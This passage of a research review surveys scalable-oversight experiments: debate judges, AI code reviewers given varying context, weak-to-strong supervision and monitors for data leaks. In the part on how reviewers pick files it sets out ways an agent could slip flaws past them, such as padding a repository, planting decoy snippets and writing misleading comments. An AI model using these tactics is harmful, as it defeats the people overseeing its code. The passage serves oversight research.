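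Comparing debate with consultancy does not solve the problem either, because a judge always hears the case for the right answer in a debate but only half the time in a consultancy. This gives debate an advantage regardless of how well anyone argues.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much better an agent does by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the method once with an agent arguing for the true answer and once with the agent arguing for the false one. Each time, the judge states the probability that the agent's answer is right. The agent score difference is

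log(probability when the agent is truthful) − log(probability when it lies)

If the judge gives a truthful agent 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference in natural logs is about 0.29, so the judge rewards honesty. The difference is zero for a judge that believes everything, which gives both agents 1, and for an unaided judge with no idea of the answer, which gives both 0.5.

The measure puts very different methods on one scale and does not reward blind trust, but it only partly solves the problem of hidden evidence. If two identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent takes. The two probabilities then add up to 1, and the measure only restates the judge's confidence in the true answer. If a debate over a hidden story raises that confidence from 50% to 80%, the score rises from zero to log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, even if the judge only read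 one decisive quotation. Such a debate would reward honesty when an overseer lacks the same kind of information. The score does not show whether it would do so when an overseer has the information but cannot understand it.

The researchers tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a calculator for some of the agents. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than having the judge answer alone, possibly because the judge's questions gave the adviser more chances to mislead. The researchers told the agents to lie, so the results depend on how well current models lie when instructed to.

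### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues compared hidden and open evidence directly, using nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge and debaters had the same material. The ninth set used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters in every set, but the judge varied. The table compares debate with having the judge answer alone, without the article in the three sets that had one.

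| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The two judges in the middle are the most relevant to scalable oversight because they were weaker than the debaters but able to follow an argument. Debate helped both when the article was hidden, but only GPT-3.5 when nothing was hidden, and the evidence for that second benefit was modest (a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time).

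Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate even when the article was hidden. Debaters can pass on information only if the judge can use it, so an overseer that lacks both information and ability may need help with both.

All four judges did best when they could read the article. Even Gemma 7B, a weak judge, did better with the article than with stronger models arguing about it. This suggests that when a code reviewer lacks a file that it would be able to read, the best remedy is to provide the file.

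The debaters' skill also mattered more when the article was hidden. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges then depend on the debaters for facts they cannot look up. An experiment with hidden evidence may therefore overstate how much a better debater would help a judge who already has the facts.

Lack of practice may also explain the weak results when nothing was hidden from the judge. Developers train language models mostly to answer questions directly, so the models may have had little practice at judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge debates or using human judges.

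Debate did have one advantage that doesn't show up in average accuracy. When a lone AI adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges found it about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When the AI could choose its side in a debate, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices, though they also rejected more correct ones. Debate may still be better for an overseer whose main job is to catch errors.

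### Overseers who check only a part

The debate experiments hid evidence to make the judge weaker, but OpenAI has also limited what judges see to make oversight easier. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People could judge each step quickly without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, and about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people.

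A rater in this system sees very little of the book but has the text needed to judge one step. A reviewer given random files also sees a small part of the repository, but those files may have nothing to do with the patch.

Splitting up the work can still lose information between steps. Suppose a detail in chapter 3 is essential to the plot, and each of three rounds of summarising keeps it 90% of the time. It reaches the final summary with probability 0.9³, or 73%. If the first round drops it, raters in later rounds cannot notice, because their text no longer contains it. Similarly, the find_orders file could be summarised only as "looks up a customer's orders", which would be accurate but would leave out the one fact that makes the patch dangerous.

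An experiment based on the party game Codenames tested overseers with weaknesses that the researchers had programmed in. A language model had to give a one-word clue that would lead its partner to six good words and away from four bad ones. The partner was a short program that guessed words in order of similarity to the clue and stopped when it hit a bad word. The overseer, another short program, estimated how many good words the partner would guess.

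One kind of overseer was negligent and ignored two of the four bad words, and another was biased and misjudged how similar some words were to the clue. The researchers trained a critic to point out any bad word that the partner would guess too early. This fully made up for negligence, because the overseer only had to check the word that the critic named, but it did not help with bias, because the biased overseer still got the comparison wrong.

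Negligence here works like missing information, and bias works like missing ability. The researchers programmed the overseers, so this result follows from their design and is not evidence about human overseers. But it shows why a method that fixes one weakness can fail to fix the other.

Some runs also gave the model a reason to exploit the overseer by adding a bonus for the difference between the flawed overseer's estimate and a correct one. With no critic and an overseer that ignored just one bad word, a moderate bonus cut the true score by about 0.65 words per clue. The overseer's estimate fell by only 0.05, so the overseer would hardly have noticed the decline.

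### Human and AI judges in 2026

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a comparison of human and AI judges in which nobody hid a text from the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, a European fusion reactor had either set a record for sustained energy or failed to sustain a reaction. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true and false statements over three rounds. The judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

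The human judges, who were not experts, improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Another group, who questioned a single adviser, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The AI judges had no common pattern:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
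| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant.

The human gain is probably smaller than it looks, because that group's initial accuracy was unusually low. Two other groups read a debate and then discussed the question with other judges. After reading but before the discussion, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, and neither rise was significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, a real improvement that still left people wrong on about two questions in five.

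The AI judges had less room to improve because they could already answer most of the questions. Debate rarely corrected AI judges that Carro and colleagues had instructed to hold a false belief. With debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. That would explain why Khan and colleagues' AI judges gained so much from debates about a story they had never seen. But the judges in the 2026 experiment may also have been following the instruction to hold a false belief, so their results are weak evidence about how AI models treat their own beliefs.

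Like Kenton and colleagues, Carro and colleagues wanted the gap between judge and debater to rest on more than hidden information. They argue that choosing judges who do worse on a wide range of tests captures more differences, including persuasiveness. Asking each question before the debate also shows whether the judge already knew the answer.

This design has its own problems, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Several of the AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters. The questions required specialist knowledge but no long chains of reasoning. The human judges mostly lacked facts, and many of them could probably have settled a question with a search engine. Prior knowledge is part of a judge's capability, but a judge who needs one fact is in much the same position as a judge who needs one page of a story. The experiment therefore tests missing knowledge better than it tests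 an inability to follow a difficult argument.

Its human judges reached 58%, while Khan and colleagues' reached 88%, and the difference may also be due to the kind of evidence available. Khan and colleagues' debaters could prove what the story said with a genuine quotation. The debaters in 2026 had no shared source to quote, so a judge had to weigh one confident claim against another. Code review is closer to the hidden-story experiments in this respect, because a reviewer can check a debater's claim against the file.

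## Experiments that vary how much code a reviewer is given

Overman and Bayati gave every random-file reviewer four files, so their results can't show whether those files helped. Other researchers have had the same model review the same work with different amounts of information. Extra information helped a great deal in some of these experiments and not at all in others.

### Patch alone or whole repository

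*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained alongside its Codex programming agents. According to the paper, most earlier AI reviewers read only the patch, sometimes with a few lines around it. In the paper's experiment, GPT-5 reviewed recent changes to popular open-source projects, and people judged its comments. With only the patch, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also reported many that were not real. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

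A reviewer can usually catch more problems only by raising more false alarms. OpenAI could shift this balance just by changing its reviewer's instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many as possible. More information can help a reviewer catch more problems and raise fewer false alarms, as when it opens the file that defines find_orders and no longer has to guess.

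The reviewer gained the ability to run code as well as access to more files, so the experiment does not isolate the value of seeing more files. Running the project's tests can reveal that a patch breaks something even if the reviewer never opens the relevant file.

OpenAI set its reviewer to miss more problems in exchange for higher precision, the share of its reports that are correct, because programmers stop using a tool that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues judge whether a comment is worth making by

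P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 20% chance of being right, takes half an hour to check, and wastes another half hour if it is wrong. If a correct comment would save two hours of repairs, the expected value is 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.5 hours, so the reviewer should stay silent. If it would prevent a security breach and save 100 hours, the expected value is 20 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 19.1 hours. A reviewer that looks for sabotage should therefore report much weaker suspicions than one that helps programmers with everyday bugs. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for the automated checks it uses in training, where it accepts more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

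Inside OpenAI, the reviewer comments on 36% of the patches that Codex writes entirely. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, 53% of comments on patches by people, and 52.7% of all comments. These numbers give some indication of precision, though an author may change harmless code or ignore a real bug. They don't measure recall, because nobody counts the bugs that the reviewer missed.

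The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and Trębacz and colleagues take the similar response rates as a sign that the model has not learned to get bad code past its own review. But a bug that both the writer and the reviewer overlook produces no comment, so it can't affect the response rate, which limits what OpenAI can conclude about its own oversight. When the researchers gave the reviewer smaller reasoning budgets, it still found a large share of the known problems, but its recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

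### More context, lower scores

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 100 pull requests, which are patches that programmers submit for review with a title and description. The comments of the original human reviewers served as the answer key. Each model reviewed every pull request with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Contents | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| A | Patch, a short summary of it, and basic details | 2,000 tokens |
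| B | The same, plus related code from outside the patch | 2,200 tokens |
| C | The same as B, plus outlines of the tests | 2,500 tokens |

With prompt A, the models found between 21% and 31% of the problems that people had raised. For the other prompts, Kumar reports only a composite score that rewards correct findings and subtracts points for invented ones and repetition.

| Reviewer | A | B | C |
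|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.147 | 0.110 | 0.105 |

All eight models scored lower with the longer prompts, B and C, than with prompt A, although two scored slightly higher with C than with B. The eight included Haiku 4.5, which Overman and Bayati used for their random-file reviewers. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model found fewer problems, because reporting more false ones would also lower it. Scores fell most on the pull requests where extra code should have helped most. On those whose problems depended on unchanged code in the same file, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 with prompt A to 0.10 with prompt B.

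Kumar gives two explanations that do not fit together well. One is that the benefit of context depends on how it is selected, and Kumar cites LAURA, a system that improved its reviews by retrieving relevant material. The other is that the selection was already good, because a program had extracted the relevant functions and traced which files import which, so the models must have failed to focus on the changed lines. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it never compares two selections of the same length.

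Limits on prompt length also contributed to the low detection rates. The prompts had room for at most four files of the patch and about 1,200 tokens of changes, but the median pull request in the full benchmark changed six files and added 158 lines. Even the reviewers with "only the patch" must often have been given only part of it, and some of the human comments probably concerned lines that were not in the prompt.

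### Three retrieved snippets

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of selecting context. Its dataset contains 1,505 problems in 200 pull requests from 50 projects. Experienced engineers confirmed each problem and recorded how much code a reviewer would need to notice it. The patch was enough for 50% of the problems. Another 34% required the rest of the edited file, and 15% required other files or information about the pull request.

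Five models then reviewed the patches alone, with three snippets that shared words with the patch, or with three snippets that a language model rated as similar in meaning. They found the following shares of the problems:

| Reviewer | Patch alone | Snippets with similar words | Snippets with similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
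| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 27.4% | 26.2% | 24.3% |

(The figures for similar words come from the paper's breakdown by kind of problem, because the matching rows in its summary table appear to be in the wrong order.)

Retrieval made almost no difference, even on the problems that required other files. Claude found 38.6% of those problems with the patch alone and at most 40.8% with snippets. It could find problems without the necessary files because a reviewer can suspect a problem that it cannot confirm. Only about 9% of Claude's comments were correct when it saw the patch alone, so it was raising many suspicions. The answer key also favours problems that models can find, since about three-quarters of it came from AI reviews that the engineers had checked.

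More context sometimes improves reviews. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) gave a reviewer one changed section of a file, with or without neighbouring code and similar past changes. The best combination raised a measure of review quality by 3.76 percentage points when the reviewer could list several issues, but by only 1.16 points when it had to name a single main issue.

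These results suggest that four random files are a poor choice of what to give a reviewer to read. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the rest of the edited file matters for more than twice as many problems as everything outside that file, and a random draw will usually miss it. Other files may matter more in private company code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified 46% of the bugs in its open-source sample as visible in the patch, compared with 23% in two large company repositories.

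### How unrelated files distract a reviewer

Every irrelevant line in a prompt makes it harder for a language model to work out which parts matter. The average file in a SWE-bench repository has about 146 lines, so four files come to about 580. A 20-line patch would then be 3% of the code in the prompt. Kumar's longest prompt, by contrast, was only a quarter longer than the shortest, and the added code came from a program designed to find relevant material.

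Irrelevant material also gives a reviewer more to object to. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI auditor check programs that each carried out one step of a scientific problem. One version of the instructions opened with the whole problem. The other named the step as the task and put the whole problem last, marked as background. The programs were identical. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs with the first version and 36.0% with the second. With the first version, it sometimes objected that a single step did not solve the whole problem. The share of defective programs it flagged was also lower with the second version, at 72.8% compared with 87.7%.

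Randomly chosen files can mislead a reviewer in a similar way, because Overman and Bayati's reviewers also had to judge whether a patch fitted the project's style. A reviewer that draws four old test files may find a normal patch unusual, while one that draws files from the same part of the project as the patch may not.

A small amount of distraction is enough to outweigh the benefit of random files. Suppose one file in 1,000 reveals a flaw. Drawing it raises the reviewer's chance of catching the flaw by 50 percentage points, while four irrelevant files lower that chance by 1 point. The average effect of drawing four files is

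0.004 × 50 − 0.996 × 1 = −0.8 points

The files would help on average only if the distraction lowered performance by less than about 0.2 points. The net effect is better when many files contain the same clue, or when the reviewer only needs a general sense of how the project works.

The missing comparison, with and without random files, would also need to keep the number of reviewers fixed. On a set of general programming problems, Dong's auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs in a single reading, and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings of the same material. It also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs in at least one of the eight. If ten reviewers given random files catch more flaws than one, the cause may be the extra readings and not the extra files.

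### Eleven planted flaws

In *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026), recall improved much more, from 54.5% to 90.9%. The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, an open model small enough to run on a home computer. Winninger designed 11 backdoors, and Claude Opus 4.6 inserted them into a Python program of about 500 lines. None of the backdoors changed the program's results on its test data.

The program came in a plain version and a constrained version. The constrained code had precise data types and stricter automatic checks, and each file stated its own rules, such as "scoring is stateless". The plain code kept such rules in separate documents. The reviewer read one function at a time and answered several narrow questions about it. In half of the conditions, it also received a documentation tool's summary of the code the function depended on.

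| | Plain code | Constrained code |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documentation tool | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| With the documentation tool | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The headline figures compare opposite corners of this table, where the code was different, the reviewer could see more of the rules, and it also received the tool's summaries. The average amount of text per function rose from about 1,300 characters to 6,000. Constrained code could also prompt an extra question, because the reviewer checked a function against its file's rules only if the file stated some. The two plain-code conditions are the closest to a test of information alone, because the code was the same in both. The reviewer caught three more flaws when it received the tool's output.

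One flaw was in a function that calculated results for each category of test question but worked only if the questions arrived sorted by category. The faulty lines were the same in both versions, but the reviewer caught the flaw only in the constrained version, where a note in the file said that questions could arrive in any order. Without that note, nobody could tell from the function alone whether relying on sorted questions was a bug or a reasonable assumption. It is also unclear what the reviewer saw in the weakest condition, because one appendix says that it received the separate documents with the rules and another says that it received only the function.

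Eleven cases are too few to measure the size of the improvement. Each flaw is worth 9.1 percentage points, and the whole rise comes from four flaws that the reviewer caught in the fullest condition and missed in the weakest. If the conditions made no difference, all four would still point the same way with probability

2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5%

If the flaws were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be 23% to 83% for the lower figure and 59% to nearly 100% for the higher one. Winninger chose the flaws, however, so these intervals understate the uncertainty. Winninger also wrote the rules for scoring the answers and calls the experiment preliminary.

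An earlier version of the experiment, which asked the reviewer a single general question per function, had the opposite result. The reviewer caught five of eight flaws in the weakest condition and four in the fullest. Winninger suggests that a small model stops after the first obvious problem, and that more text makes it stop sooner. When asked several narrow questions instead, the reviewer caught seven of the same eight flaws in the fullest condition. It could use the extra information only once someone had divided up the task, so its failures were partly due to a lack of ability rather than a lack of information.

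### Finished paper or full record

The largest and clearest effect of extra information comes from audits of research, where the auditor checks an AI system's experiments. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied AI scientist systems, which run experiments and write papers about them. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for four kinds of fault using either the finished paper alone or the paper with the experiment logs and code. For each kind of fault, the researchers used 200 cases, half of them faulty.

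| Fault | Caught, paper alone | Caught, full record | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy tests | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Training on the test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Choosing a flattering measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about the same as guessing, to 74.0%. The same model was the auditor in both conditions, so the difference came from the information it had. The gain was large because the missing material often contained the only evidence. For example, if a system runs 20 experiments and reports the best one, the other 19 appear in the logs but not in the paper. A reviewer that reads a whole patch, by contrast, has at least seen the code that will run.

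The logs were also unusually good evidence in this experiment. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' real work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. When they made a program train on its test data, they edited the logs to match. They acknowledge that their method may fail on faults that leave no trace in the logs. An agent that wanted to hide a fault would try to keep it out of the logs.

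Even when given everything, the auditor made many mistakes. At these average rates, if only 50 of 1,000 projects had a fault, it would catch 39 of them and wrongly flag 285 of the 950 sound projects.

### Who chooses the files

A reviewer can rarely read the whole repository, so it reads only some of the files. These can be picked at random or chosen by a search program, the reviewer itself or the agent.

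**Random choice** is the hardest for an agent to predict, but the reviewer will usually miss a flaw that only one file reveals. An agent can also lower the odds of drawing that file by making the repository bigger. If it adds 1,000 trivial files to a repository of 1,000, a reviewer who draws four files has a 0.2% chance of drawing the revealing one, down from 0.4%. The agent would have to add them gradually, since a patch with 1,000 new files would look suspicious.

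Retrieval would easily find the file that defines find_orders, because its name appears in the patch. But it could miss a settings file that turns off the cleaning of customers' text, because that file may share no words with the patch. An agent that knows how the search works could also create decoys. If the reviewer receives the three most similar snippets, three harmless ones closely matching the patch's wording are enough to displace the dangerous one. Tracing imports between files is harder to manipulate, but it misses connections made only while the program runs.

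**A reviewer that chooses its own files** can follow up a suspicion, which none of the other methods allow. But it has to recognise which files are worth opening, and even capable reviewers leave relevant ones unread. The freedom to look anywhere may be of little use without some structure. *Active-SWE* (2026) reports that agents asked to review an entire repository at once found almost none of its recorded bugs, and did much better when they went through it file by file.

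In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 42.9% of the problems when given the patch alone, but 10.1% when it chose its own context. With its own choice of context, it wrote about a twentieth as many comments, and its precision was 39.9%, up from 8.7%. Much of the difference may therefore come from how readily it reported a problem rather than from what it had read.

An agent can influence this kind of reviewer through the comments and descriptions it writes. In one case Yang and colleagues examined, every reviewer approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for testing websites, because the patch's author had written in a code comment and in the patch description that the condition worked as intended. The author had made an honest mistake, but a dishonest agent could write the same comment.

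The agent that wrote a patch has the most information about which files and decisions matter. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers a patch and its repository, with or without the record of the agent's messages, commands and test results. With the raw record, average recall rose only from 23.0% to 25.9%, and it improved in just four of six set-ups. Rearranging the record to make it easier to use raised recall to as much as 30.4%. The researchers did not report whether false alarms also increased.

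In one of those records, the agent had written that its new code would still respect users' custom rules for converting data. A reviewer tested this claim and found a bug that made the code ignore those rules. But the reviewer found the bug because the agent had stated its mistaken assumption. An agent that wanted to hide the bug could leave the claim out, or record a test that it never ran.

In another of Dong's experiments, a program compared the numbers in AI-written reports with the results files and logs behind them. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own evidence, but none of the 25 whose false result also appeared in the results files and logs. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

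## Experiments that vary the reviewer's ability

If missing information is a fair model of missing ability, a weak reviewer that reads the whole repository should fail in much the same way as a strong reviewer that reads little of it. Testing this requires experiments that vary the reviewer's ability as well as what it reads.

Some experiments with weak AI supervisors measure what a strong model can learn from a weak one, not what a weak reviewer can catch. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its weak teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confident predictions. *Trust Functions* (2026) improves on this by filtering out answers the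 teacher probably got wrong, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model criticise answers instead of supplying them. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different errors from the people who will one day supervise stronger ones.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured ability with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. They had 14 language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model one score for each role. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

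1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance when the scores are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and then level off once extra ability no longer helped.

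| Game | Overseer's task | More capable overseers | More capable opponents | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | Do better | Do better, but gain less | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Do better | Do about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Do slightly better | Do much better | 10.0% |
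| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Do better | Do about the same | 9.4% |

In Debate, a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is almost no oversight at all.

The success rates are for the best number of steps in a chain of overseers, where a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The overseer then has a 50% chance of success against an opponent 400 points more capable. If a model halfway between them serves as an intermediate step, each step has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 56% because every step has to succeed.

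These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The steps must be independent, and a model that passes one step must be safe to trust at the next. Skill must also keep following the fitted lines, but the 14 models span only 274 points of general Elo, so a 400-point gap is wider than any the researchers tested. Chatbot Arena scores also reflect which answers people like, which may have little to do with skill at oversight.

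Backdoor Code is the closest of the games to code review. The opponent changes a correct program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong answer on one input the opponent has chosen. The overseer reads the whole program, with the comments removed, and says whether it contains a backdoor. Only the secret input is hidden, so the overseer's disadvantage is almost entirely one of capability.

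The results are still weak evidence of how hard a strong agent's flaws are to find. An opponent that fails to produce a working backdoor in five attempts loses, and more capable models won more often because they produced working backdoors more often. Overseers were no more likely to miss working backdoors from more capable models than from less capable ones. Suppose overseers catch 60% of working backdoors. If a weak opponent produces one in 30% of games and a strong opponent does so in 90%, the overseer's win rate falls from 88% against the weak opponent to 64% against the strong one, with no change in detection.

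### Claims and checks

A reviewer's success also depends on whether what it reads contains enough information to judge the code. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to solve SWE-bench issues. Of these, 101 failed the benchmark's official tests, most often because the patch left out required behaviour.

To fix one issue, the agent had to make Django, a tool for building websites, reject any value other than True or False in a certain kind of database search. Its patch checked whether the value was in the list (True, False) and included a new test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepted 1. Nothing is hidden from the reviewer, but to catch the bug it has to know this fact about Python and realise that it matters.

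Six models, which the researchers call weak because they are smaller or older than the agent, chose to accept, reject or answer "uncertain". Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- **Testimony** is the agent's own account, including its summary and the test output in its record.
- **Structured evidence** is an organised list of the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions, which nobody has checked.
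- **Grounded evidence** comes from a check that the review system ran itself.

The agent's testimony did little to help reviewers catch omissions. Nine of the 32 patches in a development set had omissions, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest reviewer, accepted all nine when it saw only the patch. Even with the agent's full record, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught only 17% of the omissions.

The researchers then compared structured evidence with the official test results, using the other 122 patches. The "caught" columns give each reviewer's recall, and the "over-rejected" columns give its false-positive rate.

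| Reviewer | Structured: caught | Structured: over-rejected | Official results: caught | Official results: over-rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With structured evidence, the six reviewers differed mainly in how readily they rejected patches. A reviewer that rejects at random would reject correct and incorrect patches at the same rate, and these reviewers' two rates differed by at most 10 percentage points. Only 32 of the patches were correct, so each difference has a standard error of about 10 points, and none of the reviewers was clearly better than guessing.

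The official test results helped reviewers enormously, but Guo and colleagues had used the same tests to decide which patches were defective, and they told reviewers in the prompt to reject any patch that failed them. Reviewers only had to read the result correctly. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit, since a company reviewing a new patch has no official tests. The comparison shows that small models can use a decisive check, but not that they can judge code as well as large ones.

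Some reviewers still misread the test results. Llama rejected 10 of a separate set of 61 correct patches. In the cases the researchers examined, it wrote that the tests had failed while citing a line showing that they had passed. The two larger reviewers made no such mistake on these patches. Missing information would not explain this error, because Llama had the correct result in front of it.

The same experiment included 137 submissions in which the agent had changed no code, so the right answer was to reject them. When both models saw only the issue and the empty patch, the weaker model, Llama, accepted 64 of them, while the more capable GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" on 126. An operator can act on "uncertain", for example by running another check.

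### Tests written for the review

Guo and colleagues replaced the official tests by having a model write a new test for each patch. The review system first ran each test on the repository without the patch and kept it if it failed because the requested behaviour was missing. It discarded tests that passed or failed for another reason, such as a faulty set-up. It then ran each remaining test on the patched repository.

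This filter ensures that a test checks something the patch was supposed to change, but not that it checks everything the patch was supposed to change. In the Django example, a test that tried the word "yes" would fail before the patch and pass after it, even though the number 1 would still get through.

The full procedure worked as follows:

1. Reject a submission that changes no code.
2. Reject a patch that causes an error detectable without running the program.
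3. If a generated test survives the filter, accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
4. Otherwise, have Llama review the patch five times and take the majority verdict.

| Agent under review | Patches | Decided | Wrong decisions | Defects caught | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 121 | 89% | 33% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 86% | 26% | 80% | 67% |

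("Wrong decisions" is the share of decided cases that the procedure got wrong.)

A rule that rejected every patch would have made fewer wrong decisions than the procedure did. Only 32 of the 121 GPT-5.4 patches were correct, so the rule would have been wrong 26% of the time and never undecided. Such a rule would be useless, but it shows that the error rate makes the procedure look better than it was, since the procedure rejected defective patches only 10 percentage points more often than correct ones.

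The automatic checks decided only 36 of the 121 cases, and 19 of the 21 wrong rejections came from Llama in the last step. The generated tests also seem to have been weak evidence of whether a patch was correct. When a test failed, the patch was defective 82% of the time, compared with 74% overall, and when a test passed, the patch was correct 30% of the time, compared with 26% overall.

### Knowing what to check

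A reviewer can have enough evidence and ability to find a flaw but not think to look for it. Guo and colleagues removed part of the logic from 15 correct patches and gave reviewers structured evidence. Llama caught 7% of the omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%, but both caught all 15 when the researchers added a line naming what was missing. Most of the difference between the two models came from working out what might be missing rather than confirming that it was.

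*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separated evidence from instructions more precisely. A customer of a shared AI service asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. An AI monitor must then decide whether the value leaked from another customer's data. Nobody can tell from the conversation alone if the leaked value is a plausible address, but if the assistant gives the delivery address as "O+", a blood group, something has clearly gone wrong.

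Xu calculated the best score that any monitor could get:

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on leaks and on clean conversations. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of conversation differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If half of the leaks are of the wrong type, TV is 0.5 and the limit on balanced accuracy is 75%. A monitor reaches this limit by blocking every value of the wrong type and approving the rest.

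When leaks looked exactly like clean answers, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible. When every leak was of the wrong type, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right type for the field. The average for the seven models in this comparison rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The instruction made no difference when leaks and clean answers looked alike, as follows from the formula.

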